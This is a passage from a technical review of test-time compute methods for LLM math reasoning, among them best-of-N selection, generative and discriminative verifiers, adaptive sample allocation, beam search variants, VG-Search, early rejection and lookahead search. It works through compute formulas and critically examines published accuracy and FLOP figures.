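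Drawing more samples produces more incorrect solutions as well as more correct ones. With perfect selection, the chance of failure is about e^(−Np), where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. With an imperfect verifier and normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues show that the chance of failure falls only polynomially in N, even when conditions favour the correct solutions. In unfavourable conditions, accuracy declines as N grows, an effect known as over-optimisation.

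Recent reasoning models still have a gap between coverage and accuracy, though a smaller one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) pools 120 problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two other 2025 contests. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 75.56% of them with one sample, and at least one of 80 samples was correct on 91.67%, but voting over the 80 reached only 78.33%. Selecting the solution with the generator's highest average log-probability per token gave 65.83%, about ten points below the single-sample accuracy. A verifier with access to the reference answers reached 89.17%, which confirms that most of the loss came from selection, though such a verifier couldn't be used in practice.

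### Verifiers that score and verifiers that reason

The verifiers described so far are called discriminative and produce a score in one forward pass. A generative verifier writes a critique of the solution before giving its verdict, and it can write several critiques and average the resulting verdicts. Generating each critique may take as much compute as generating a solution.

Montgomery and colleagues compared both kinds on AIME 2025. As the previous section described, their small discriminative verifier added only about 2% to the FLOPs used for sampling, while one critique of each solution by the generative verifier took over 50% more than the sampling itself. With the discriminative verifier and N = 32, they report these accuracies, in per cent:

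| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 |

On AIME 2025, plain best-of-N did 5.8 points worse than majority voting. The scores it uses to choose a solution became useful once the researchers combined them with agreement between solutions. The method in the last row averages the scores of the n solutions that share an answer and subtracts 0.5 × ln N/(n + 1), so an answer that appears only once needs a much higher score to be chosen than a common one.

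The weighted vote's 2.2-point lead over majority voting on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one problem out of 30. The published error margins of about half a point cover only the variation from repeated draws from the same 128 solutions per problem, so they don't account for the choice of problems. The lead is still believable because it also appears on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks.

Given the same small compute budget, methods that combine the discriminative verifier's scores with votes beat the generative verifier, by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per problem and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. The generative verifier overtakes them at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs if it writes two critiques per solution, its best setting. With one critique per solution, it does not catch up at any N up to 128.

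The number of candidates explains much of this. A budget of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs is enough for about eight solutions with discriminative scores, but only two solutions with two critiques each. At the reversal point, the numbers are about 34 and nine. By then, generating more solutions helps little, and selecting better among them helps more.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared generative verification with majority voting, using the same model to write solutions and critiques. If a critique is λ times as long as a solution, S solutions with K critiques each cost

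S(1 + λK),

measured in units of one solution. Their trained verifiers had λ = 2, based on the length limits for each kind of text, so a solution with 32 critiques cost as much as 65 solutions without any. Earlier comparisons had held the number of solutions fixed. On that basis, the verifier matched voting on MATH with a quarter of the solutions. At equal compute, voting was ahead until the budget became large:

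| Generator and benchmark | Compute to match voting's best | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The multiples are relative to the compute at which voting reached its best accuracy. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so the 3.8% gain is about five problems. The formula leaves out the compute the verifier uses to read each solution. If critiques of one solution share a cache, reading adds about one unit per solution. This makes little difference with 32 critiques (66 units instead of 65), but with a single critique it raises the compute from three units to four.

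A verifier trained for the task needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt. The gains were largest on the hardest MATH problems, at up to 30% in relative terms. Singhi and colleagues found that, with a generative verifier, the best number of solutions grows as compute to the power 0.57 and the best number of critiques as compute to the power 0.39. With 16 times the budget, that means about five times as many solutions and three times as many critiques.

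### Choosing N for each problem

Giving every problem the same N wastes compute on easy ones. If each sample has probability p of being correct, the expected number of samples until the first correct solution is 1/p. For four problems with p = 0.8, 0.3, 0.02 and 0.001, the expected total is about 1,055 samples. Giving each problem the 1,000 samples that the hardest one needs on average would take 4,000.

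Zuo and Zhu (2026), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, present an algorithm for allocating samples across a pool of problems. They treat allocation as a bandit problem, the statistical task of dividing limited trials among options with unknown payoffs. In each round, the algorithm samples one more solution to every open problem, and it closes a problem once a solution's score reaches a threshold. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B with an average of 16 samples per problem matched its accuracy with 32 samples for every problem. On AIME 2025, the algorithm instead closed a problem when enough of its answers agreed, and Qwen3-4B with an average of eight samples matched its accuracy with 32 for every problem.

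These are twofold and fourfold savings, but the paper's headline improvements of 11.1 points on MATH-500 and 10.8 on AIME 2025 are in coverage. The reported accuracy gains at equal budgets were between 1.4 and 3.4 points, and the 3.33-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to one more problem solved. The theoretical guarantee assumes that a score passes the threshold exactly when the solution is correct. A real verifier sometimes gives a wrong solution a high score, and the algorithm then stops too early.

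Giving up on problems the model is unlikely to solve also saves samples. In the four-problem example, the hardest problem takes 95% of them. Zuo and Zhu tested a rule that favoured problems with varied answers, using MATH-500 problems that a small Llama model had failed 16 times. The rule directed more samples to the problems the model could eventually solve. Problems the model failed 500 times often produced incomplete or badly formatted answers, which varied less.

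A method that handles one problem at a time comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OptScale*. It looks for the smallest N that gives a probability α of at least one score reaching a chosen threshold. If F is the share of solutions that score below the threshold, then

N = ln(1 − α)/ln F,

rounded up. This is the coverage formula again, with a high score in place of a correct answer. The algorithm first samples about a third of the maximum N, fits a bell-shaped curve to the scores to estimate F, and updates the estimate as more scores arrive. The version with a trained predictor of the curve's mean and spread produced these results:

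| Generator and maximum N | Benchmark | Tokens, fixed N | Tokens, OptScale | Saving | Accuracy, fixed N | Accuracy, OptScale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 64 | MATH-500 | 174,693 | 76,284 | 56% | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 64 | AIME 2024 | 637,293 | 343,491 | 46% | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 64 | AIME 2025 | 676,533 | 649,900 | 4% | 53.3 | 53.3 |
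| QwQ-32B, 60 | MATH-500 | 230,402 | 106,412 | 54% | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| QwQ-32B, 60 | AIME 2024 | 649,256 | 375,208 | 42% | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B, 60 | AIME 2025 | 721,405 | 516,346 | 28% | 66.7 | 70.0 |

The token counts cover only generation, but sampling fewer solutions also reduces scoring. Because the verifier was a 7-billion-parameter PRM, the total FLOPs saved for the smaller generator would be roughly twice the estimate from tokens alone. However, the savings on MATH-500 look less impressive when compared with a smaller fixed N. With N = 8, the 7-billion-parameter generator already had 94.8% accuracy using 22,135 tokens, less than a third of what OptScale used with a maximum of 64 solutions.

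Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how often using one N for a whole benchmark wastes samples. For each combination of model, benchmark and selection method, they found the smallest N (up to 128) that maximised average accuracy, then compared it with the smallest N that maximised accuracy on each individual problem. In 78 of 84 combinations, problems needed on average less than half of the shared N. For Qwen3-4B with majority voting, problems needed on average 6% of it on MATH-500 and 18% on AIME 2025. Not all of the excess samples can be saved in practice, because a problem the model never solves counts as needing one sample, and identifying such problems requires the answer key.

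The paper's remedy is to predict N before sampling starts, using the generator's internal state after it has processed the problem. This increased the share of the sampling budget that was actually needed three- to sixfold on average. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.1%. The paper reports memory and time instead of FLOPs.

Other approaches use a small first batch to decide how much more to sample. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) uses the highest scores in the batch to predict the best score at a larger N. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) allows at most one more batch and makes it less likely when the first was slow. Neither paper shows that its method improves accuracy per FLOP on mathematics. Li and colleagues measure the verifier's score, which can rise without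 more correct answers, and Jacobson and colleagues simulated their method on a benchmark of human preferences.

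## Beam search over reasoning steps

Best-of-N uses as much compute on a solution that goes wrong in its second step as on a correct one. Beam search can drop such a solution after that step and use the saved compute to extend better prefixes.

### The algorithm with 16 candidates

Most later work follows the version that Snell and colleagues tested. It has two settings: the number of candidates per iteration, N, and the number of continuations of each kept prefix, M. With N = 16 and M = 4, it works like this:

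1. The generator samples 16 first steps from the prompt.
2. A PRM scores all 16 prefixes.
3. The program keeps the N/M = 4 prefixes with the highest scores and discards the other 12.
4. The generator samples four next steps for each kept prefix, which makes 16 candidates again.
5. The program repeats scoring, selection and sampling until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit, such as 40 iterations.

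Beam search programs differ in how they choose the final answer. Snell and colleagues take a weighted vote over the N solutions left at the end, and Chen and colleagues take a majority vote. The program in *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) runs for at most 24 iterations and returns the highest-scoring solution that has a complete boxed answer. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for beam search even if their searches produce the same solutions.

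Beam search can solve a problem more often than independent sampling. Suppose a solution has 12 steps, each step is correct with probability 0.8, and one wrong step ruins the answer. A single sample succeeds 7% of the time, and at least one of 16 independent samples succeeds 68% of the time. With a perfect verifier, beam search would almost always succeed, because it needs only one correct candidate at each step.

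In *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a hard AIME 2025 problem on which only 6.2% of independent solutions were correct. They paused 64 solutions midway, ranked them with a small scoring model, and sampled 64 continuations of the top-ranked one, of which 87.5% were correct. On another problem, the same procedure raised the rate from 1.6% to 39.1%. They chose these problems as illustrations, so the figures show how much continuing from a good partial solution can help, not the average gain from search. Real verifiers also make mistakes, and the search can't return to a partial solution it has discarded.

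Beam search over steps takes its name from an older method that works on single tokens. Token-level beam search extends each kept text by every possible next token, then keeps the texts to which the generator assigns the highest probability. It needs no verifier or random sampling, but the most probable solution to a mathematics problem may well be wrong. Step-level beam search samples its candidates and ranks them by a verifier's estimate of whether they will lead to a correct answer.

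### Two meanings of "beam width"

Snell and colleagues use "beam width" for M, the number of continuations of each kept prefix. Other researchers use it for the number of prefixes kept. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026), for example, describes a beam width of k in which each of the k surviving prefixes gets n continuations. Both definitions give a beam width of 4 when N = 16 and M = 4, but when N = 64 and M = 4, the first gives 4 and the second gives 16. It is clearer to call M the branching factor and reserve "beam width" for N/M, the number of prefixes kept.

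Doubling the beam width can quadruple the compute, double it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the researchers hold fixed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps four prefixes throughout and gives each of them 4, 8 or 12 continuations, so a search with "beam width 4" can have 16, 32 or 48 candidates per iteration. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) gives the number of scores per step as on the order of k² for a width of k, which is correct if each of the k prefixes gets k continuations. In *From Correctness to Utility*, each of b kept prefixes gets N/b continuations, so the number of candidates stays at N whatever b is.

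Snell and colleagues describe the number of candidates their beam search keeps in two different ways. According to the text, the program keeps the top N/M candidates, but according to the caption of their diagram, it keeps the top M. They tested M = 4 and M = √N with up to 256 candidates. At N = 256, the two descriptions agree for M = √N, where the program keeps 16 prefixes. For M = 4, it keeps 64 prefixes according to the text and four according to the caption.

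### What a search costs

At each iteration, the generator writes N steps, just as it would if it were writing N independent solutions in parallel. If a solution has S steps of t tokens and the prompt has a tokens, a generator with G parameters uses

2G(a + NSt)

FLOPs. In the worked example, that is 135.8 TFLOPs for 16 candidates, exactly as in best-of-16. The difference between the methods lies in scoring, because the PRM has to produce 192 scores at 12 different times instead of reading 16 finished solutions. For a verifier with V parameters, the three charging rules give these totals:

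| Rule for the verifier | Verifier FLOPs | Verifier TFLOPs | Beam search, total | Best-of-16, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token per score | 2VNS | 2.7 | 138.5 | 136.0 |
| Every token once | 2VN(a + St) | 156.8 | 292.6 | 292.6 |
| Whole prefix at every score | 2VN[Sa + tS(S + 1)/2] | 1,142.4 | 1,278.2 | 292.6 |

The middle row counts the verifier's processing of the prompt once per candidate. If all candidates shared the verifier's cache of the prompt, the total would be 271.6 TFLOPs. Beam search uses the same amount of compute as best-of-N if the verifier keeps its cache between steps, and more than four times as much if the verifier starts again from the prompt at each step.

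Compute is proportional to N under every rule. It also grows in proportion to the number of steps if their length stays the same, except under the whole-prefix rule, where the verifier's compute grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. M does not appear in any of the formulas and only determines how strongly the search concentrates on its best prefixes. With M = 1, the search keeps every prefix and is the same as independent sampling, while with M = N it keeps a single prefix at each step.

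The generator's total also depends on the program caching the keys and values of the four prefixes it keeps, so that the next 16 steps can build on them. If the program discarded the keys and values and recomputed each kept prefix once per iteration, the generator would process another 17,600 tokens. That would add 246.4 TFLOPs, almost twice what it uses to write the steps.

Measured token counts show that equal generation is only an approximation. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, ran both methods with N = 32 and counted the tokens generated per problem:

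| Generator | Benchmark | Best-of-N | Beam search | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 18,788 | 22,771 | +21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 33,344 | 55,150 | +65% |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | MATH-500 | 16,774 | 21,397 | +28% |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 30,316 | 39,635 | +31% |

Beam search can generate more tokens than best-of-N at equal N, for at least two plausible reasons. The PRM may give higher scores to prefixes that lead to longer solutions. Also, when a sample ends early, best-of-N generates nothing in its place, while beam search may add another continuation of an unfinished prefix. On AIME, a comparison at equal N can therefore favour beam search considerably, even before counting the verifier's compute.

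### Diverse verifier tree search

Because each selection keeps only a few prefixes, the candidates soon become similar. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a 2024 replication of these search methods, reports that one highly scored step can reduce the whole search to a single line of reasoning.

Beam search would lose some diversity even if the scores were random. With N = 16 and M = 4, each of the 16 candidates at a selection has three siblings, so two candidates picked at random have a 3 in 15 chance of sharing a parent. The chance that their ancestors remain different is therefore 0.8 for each step back. Over the 11 links between the first step and the twelfth, that leaves a 9% chance (0.8^11) that two finished solutions started from different first steps. A PRM that strongly prefers one prefix reduces diversity faster. The final 16 solutions are then much less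 useful for voting than 16 independent ones, since most of them share the same early mistakes.

Hugging Face developed diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) to prevent this. It splits the search into N/M independent subtrees. With N = 16 and M = 4, there are four subtrees with four candidates each. In each subtree, the program keeps the candidate with the highest score, and the generator samples four continuations of it. If the four best first steps are in the same subtree, beam search would keep all four, while DVTS keeps one of them and the best step from each of the other three subtrees. The search therefore always ends with solutions from four separately sampled beginnings. The drawback is that DVTS has to continue a subtree even if all its candidates are wrong.

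DVTS generates and scores N candidates per iteration, so it has the same theoretical cost as beam search under every rule. In Hugging Face's experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, beam search was better at small N and DVTS was better at large N, where it mainly helped on easy and medium problems. Tran and colleagues found little difference at N = 32. On MATH-500, DVTS scored 0.5 points higher than beam search with the Qwen model and 0.3 points higher with Phi-4-mini. On AIME 2024, it solved one fewer problem with Qwen and the same number with Phi-4-mini.

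Tran and colleagues instead propose keeping the discarded prefixes in a pool so that the search can return to them. At each iteration, their subpool selection method draws a random subset of the pool and continues from the highest-scoring prefixes in that subset. With eight candidates per iteration, it reached 87.9% on MATH-500 using 9,076 tokens per problem, compared with 86.3% and 22,771 tokens for beam search with 32 candidates. These token counts don't include the compute needed to rebuild the caches of old prefixes.

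Backtracking explains little of that saving, however. The researchers also tested a version that always continues from the best prefixes in the whole pool. They note that it can never go back past the prefixes it has just extended, because those had the highest scores to begin with. It still reached 87.2% with 9,031 tokens. The gap was larger on AIME 2024, 20.0% against 16.7%, but that is a difference of one problem out of 30.

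### Scoring every few steps

Beam search scores every step because steps are a convenient unit, but a PRM's score often hardly changes from one step to the next. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the score differences across two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. Their method, Variable Granularity Search (VG-Search), calls the verifier once every g steps. After each selection, the generator extends every kept prefix by g − 1 steps without branching, then samples several versions of the next step for the verifier to score. With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search.

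They model the compute as

C = 2·B₁·(L/g)·[T(g − 1 + B₂)·Pg + α·B₂·Pv].

C is the total compute in FLOPs, B₁ is the number of prefixes kept, and B₂ is the number of continuations of each. L is the length of a solution in steps, T is the number of tokens per step, and g is the number of steps between selections. Pg and Pv are the parameter counts of the generator and the verifier, and α is the number of tokens counted per score, which is set to 1. The search has L/g cycles. In each cycle, the generator writes g − 1 plain steps and B₂ alternative steps for every kept prefix, and the verifier produces B₁ × B₂ scores.

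With the values of the worked example (B₁ = B₂ = 4, L = 12 and T = 50), the formula gives these totals, which leave out the prompt:

| g | Steps written | Scores | Generator TFLOPs | Verifier TFLOPs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (beam search) | 192 | 192 | 134.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 120 | 96 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 96 | 64 | 67.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 84 | 48 | 58.8 | 0.7 |
| 12 (g = L) | 60 | 16 | 42.0 | 0.2 |
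| Best-of-16, for comparison | 192 | 16 | 134.4 | 0.2 |

Almost all of the saving comes from generating less text. At g = 3, the generator writes half as many steps as in beam search, because two of every three steps have four versions instead of 16. The one-token rule makes the saving in scoring look small, but it would be substantial for a verifier that rereads the whole prefix. With such a verifier, going from g = 1 to g = 3 would reduce the total by at least 60%.

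The table also contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that VG-Search becomes equivalent to best-of-N when g = L. Best-of-16 writes 16 full solutions, or 192 steps. VG-Search with g = 12 writes 60 steps, the equivalent of five solutions, and for longer solutions this equivalent approaches B₁, which is four. The algorithm has the same limitation as the formula, since it extends only four prefixes through the long unbranched stretch. To get best-of-N at g = L, the generator would have to write all g steps separately for each of the 16 candidates. Chen and colleagues mention such a design but reject it as less efficient. Increasing g is better understood as moving VG-Search from many short-lived alternatives towards a few long ones.

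### Results for VG-Search on MATH-500 and AIME

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They chose g separately for each difficulty level, using the value with the highest accuracy on 250 other MATH problems. In the table, accuracies are in per cent, and n is the number of candidates, B₁ × B₂, with B₂ = 4:

| n | Best-of-N | Beam search | DVTS | Compute for each of these | Adaptive g | Compute, adaptive g |
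| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 87.6 | 87.0 | 89.2 | about 12,000 | 90.1 | 6,145 |
| 128 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 89.7 | about 24,000 | 90.1 | 12,290 |
| 256 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.5 | about 48,000 | 90.4 | 28,189 |

The paper labels the compute figures as FLOPs, but they are a normalised proxy. The researchers divided the formula by 2·L·Pv, which leaves

[λ·B₁(g − 1 + B₂) + B₁·B₂]/g, with λ = T·Pg/Pv.

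The figures for beam search and best-of-N fit solutions of 12 steps and a λ of about 187, which corresponds to 40 tokens per step. On that basis, one unit is 36 GFLOPs. Beam search with 64 candidates used about 432 TFLOPs per problem, and the adaptive search used 221. Counting every token once for the verifier would add only about a fifth to both totals, because the verifier is much smaller than the generator, so the adaptive search would still save almost half.

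The adaptive search uses less compute at the same n, so the fairest comparison is between rows with similar compute. At about 12,000 units, it reached 90.1% with n = 128, while beam search reached 87.0% and DVTS 89.2%, both with n = 64. Its lead is 3.1 points over beam search but only 0.9 over DVTS, or four to five problems out of 500. Beam search gained 2.3 points from n = 64 to n = 128 and then lost half a point, so differences of a point or two between settings don't mean much.

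The paper's headline gain of 3.6 points over best-of-N comes from choosing g on the test problems. The largest gain with g chosen on the validation set is 3.2 points. The method also needs each problem's difficulty label, which MATH provides but a new problem would lack. According to the appendix, all the methods chose their final answer by majority vote, so the best-of-N results probably reflect voting with little or no help from the verifier. That would explain why best-of-N accuracy doesn't improve between 64 and 256 samples.

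A second method chooses the largest g that is at least as accurate as g = 1 on the validation problems. It saved slightly more compute, reaching 88.6% accuracy with 5,543 units of compute at n = 64 and 89.9% with 11,086 units at n = 128.

The best g, the number of steps between verifier checks, depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best on MATH-500 with g = 3, reaching about 88% with roughly a quarter of the compute that g = 1 needed for 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with g = 1. A weaker generator makes more mistakes per step, so three or four unchecked steps are more likely to contain one.

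On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, every pairing of generator and verifier tended to do better with sparser scoring (g above 1) at medium and large budgets, and sometimes g = 4 was best. This is surprising because the harder problems within MATH-500 needed more frequent scoring. Chen and colleagues suggest that AIME problems may benefit from wider exploration, or that the PRM's step scores may be less reliable on them. If the second explanation is right, the advantage of sparse scoring on AIME partly reflects a poor verifier.

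They also found that scoring can be less frequent when the budget is larger. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) later proposed a theory that predicts the reverse, with scoring every step becoming worthwhile as the budget grows. The theory assumes that more frequent scoring always makes the verifier more accurate, which may not be true if the extra scores are mostly repetition.

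### Rejecting candidates in the middle of a step

VG-Search saves compute by generating fewer candidate steps. A search can also save compute by generating only the beginning of each candidate. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) have the PRM score each candidate after its first τ tokens, with τ set to 32, 64 or 128. The generator completes only the best N/M candidates, then writes M continuations of each.

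For steps of t tokens, where t is larger than τ, the generator writes

Nτ + (N/M)(t − τ)

tokens per iteration instead of Nt. With N = 16, M = 4, t = 50 and τ = 32, that is 584 tokens instead of 800, a saving of 27%. The saving approaches a factor of M as τ gets very small, and disappears if the step is already complete after τ tokens.

The method works only if the partial score predicts the final one. Cheshmi and colleagues model a step's score as a sum of independent contributions from its tokens. In this model, the score after τ of the step's L tokens has a correlation of √(τ/L) with the final score, so a correlation of 0.8 would require 64% of the tokens. They measured a correlation of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64.

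With Qwen2.5-3B as the generator and the 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd PRM, they report these results on MATH-500. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, followed by the total compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs:

| Method | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain beam search | 51.7 / 14.0 | 53.3 / 47.5 | 54.1 / 65.3 | 56.7 / 250.0 | 58.8 / 536.1 |
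| Early rejection, τ = 32 | 45.9 / 2.4 | 49.6 / 10.6 | 51.4 / 56.5 | 52.8 / 134.1 | 55.6 / 354.9 |
| Early rejection, τ = 64 | 53.9 / 2.1 | 54.2 / 9.3 | 55.6 / 42.3 | 57.1 / 112.5 | 59.3 / 263.1 |
| Early rejection, τ = 128 | 55.2 / 1.6 | 59.4 / 7.5 | 60.4 / 32.5 | 62.6 / 94.5 | 66.1 / 195.2 |

At N = 64, early rejection after 128 tokens was 7.3 points more accurate than plain beam search and used 64% less compute. Rejection after 32 tokens lost about three points. Early rejection did not improve the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 51.3% with rejection after 128 tokens and 51.4% without it. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-3B solved five of the 30 problems at N = 64 both with and without early rejection.

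The gain for Qwen is too large to be noise from the choice of problems, but its cause is unclear. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that rejecting weak candidates early makes room for new ones, but plain beam search also replaces the candidates it rejects, and both searches have N candidates per iteration.

The compute figures are harder to accept. Plain beam search used 38 times as much compute at N = 64 as at N = 4 for Qwen, and 40 times as much for Llama, although there were only 16 times as many candidates. All three rules for counting compute are proportional to N, so none of them can explain this by itself, and the paper does not state how FLOPs were counted. The increase was also uneven. Qwen's total rose by only 38% from 8 to 16 candidates, then almost quadrupled from 16 to 32.

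Longer solutions could explain part of the extra compute. If the PRM reread the whole prefix at every step, solutions with about 1.5 times as many steps would be enough to turn a 16-fold increase into a 38-fold one. Padding could also contribute, because software that processes solutions in batches may pad them to the length of the longest one, which tends to be longer in a larger batch. The published pseudocode suggests another possible explanation. Read literally, it samples N first steps for each of N beams, or 4,096 at N = 64. Over 40 iterations, the whole search would then use 38 times as much compute as at N = 4. However, it would use only 2.2 times as much at N = 8 as at N = 4, and the reported factor is 3.4.

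Other figures suggest that the counting, or the length of the solutions, varied a great deal between runs. In a breakdown that matches the totals for 32 candidates, Llama's generation on the same set of SAT questions took 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs with one PRM and 19.8 × 10¹⁸ with another. The totals are also very high. A total of 536 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs over 500 problems is more than a million TFLOPs per problem. By comparison, a 3-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM would use about 4,800 TFLOPs per problem for 64 candidates of 12 steps, with 50 tokens per step, even if the PRM reread every prefix.

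The reported savings are larger than stopping rejected candidates early can explain. At N = 4, early rejection with τ = 128 reduced Qwen's compute by a factor of 8.7, but keeping one candidate in four can reduce the text written per iteration by a factor of four at most. Compute also fell as τ rose, although a larger τ means writing more of each rejected candidate. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute this to better surviving candidates, which avoid long detours. If so, most of the saving comes from shorter solutions rather than from stopping steps early. Their correlation model supports this, since a correlation of 0.78 after 32 tokens implies a step length of about 53 tokens. If that is typical, a check after 128 tokens would rarely interrupt a step.

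### Cheaper scores and longer solutions

A search can also save compute by using a much smaller verifier. *HSRM* (2026) describes a scorer that reads the internal states the generator has already computed. It has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than a 7-billion-parameter PRM and uses about 100,000 times fewer FLOPs per candidate. The paper reports results for best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. In a beam search, the choice of rule for counting verifier compute would barely matter with such a scorer, because every rule would give a total close to the generator's 135.8 TFLOPs in the worked example.

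Gambit, a search method by Yang and colleagues, uses a scorer of this kind. It was developed for reasoning models, whose solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Gambit keeps 256 solutions in progress and uses a small two-layer network to score each one at the end of every paragraph. Every 200 tokens, it drops the 16 solutions with the lowest average scores and starts 16 new branches from the highest-scoring ones. It branches only from solutions with at least 12,000 tokens of their own, because early scores are unreliable. At the end, it chooses an answer by a vote weighted by the scores.

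This is a much gentler selection than in ordinary beam search, which replaces three quarters of its candidates at every step when M = 4. The next table compares Gambit with majority voting over 256 solutions and with a method that uses the same scorer to drop weak solutions but does not replace them. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, followed by millions of tokens per problem:

| Generator | Benchmark | Majority voting | Dropping only | Gambit |
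| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 86.7 / 6.02 | 86.7 / 3.96 | 90.0 / 3.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2026 | 86.7 / 5.82 | 87.5 / 3.51 | 88.3 / 3.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 83.3 / 6.76 | 83.3 / 3.71 | 85.8 / 4.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | AIME 2026 | 83.3 / 6.85 | 83.3 / 3.66 | 85.0 / 4.09 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 86.7 / 4.24 | 87.5 / 2.39 | 88.3 / 1.76 |
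| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2026 | 88.5 / 4.20 | 90.0 / 2.44 | 90.0 / 1.86 |

Gambit used 38% to 59% fewer tokens than voting and was never less accurate. Its largest accuracy gain was one problem, so the token saving is the more reliable result. Most of that saving comes from branching, since a new branch reuses its parent's text and cache and the generator writes only the rest. Dropping weak solutions without replacing them saved 34% to 47%, and with the DeepSeek model it used fewer tokens than Gambit.

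Token counts probably overstate the reduction in FLOPs somewhat. With the DeepSeek model on AIME 2026, Gambit's finished solutions had a median length of 35,800 tokens, including the inherited text, while voting used about 26,800 tokens per solution on average. Attention requires more compute for later tokens, so a token in one of Gambit's branches tends to require more compute than one in a voting solution.

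Ordinary PRMs have had less success on such long solutions. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that beam search with a PRM did not consistently beat methods without one. They traced this to the quality of the steps, which on average either declined throughout the search or rose to a peak and then declined. They proposed stopping the search at the peak.

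## Lookahead search and the experiment that compared all three methods

Beam search scores a step as soon as the generator writes it, when it may not yet be clear where the step leads. For example, a substitution can look sensible and still produce an equation the model cannot solve. In lookahead search, the generator writes a few more steps before the verifier scores the result, so each candidate takes several times as much compute. Snell and colleagues ran the main experiment comparing lookahead search with best-of-N and beam search, and lookahead search generally did worst.

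### The algorithm with three steps of lookahead

Lookahead search generates candidate steps in the same way as beam search and changes only how it scores them. With N = 16, M = 4 and a lookahead depth of three (k = 3), scoring and selection work like this:

1. From each of the 16 candidates, the generator writes up to three further steps at temperature 0, stopping early if the solution ends. This continuation is the candidate's rollout.
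2. The PRM scores the end of each rollout, and the program gives that score to the candidate step.
3. The program keeps the four candidates with the highest scores and discards all 16 rollouts.

The rollouts affect which steps the search keeps but do not become part of the solution. Suppose one candidate scores 0.7 immediately and 0.3 at the end of its rollout, while another scores 0.6 and then 0.8. Beam search ranks the first candidate higher, and lookahead search ranks the second higher. With k = 0 there are no rollouts, and the algorithm is ordinary beam search.

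Lookahead search also resembles Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from game-playing programs. MCTS builds a tree of positions over many rounds. In each round, it chooses branches that look promising or that it has rarely visited, follows them down the tree, adds a new position, estimates its value (often with a rollout), and updates the values of the positions above it.

Snell and colleagues describe lookahead search as a special case of MCTS without the random exploration, which they consider unnecessary once the PRM is trained. They conclude that it largely represents how MCTS-style methods would work at test time. This conclusion seems too strong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes MCTS-style reasoning as allocating rollouts in a structured way and passing the estimates back up the tree. Lookahead search gives every candidate one rollout, passes nothing back to earlier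 choices and never reopens a discarded prefix. A poor result for lookahead search is therefore only weak evidence against MCTS.

### What the rollouts cost

Snell and colleagues count lookahead search with N candidates and k lookahead steps as N(k + 1) generations, as if every candidate step came with k more. With 16 candidates and k = 3, that makes 64 generations.

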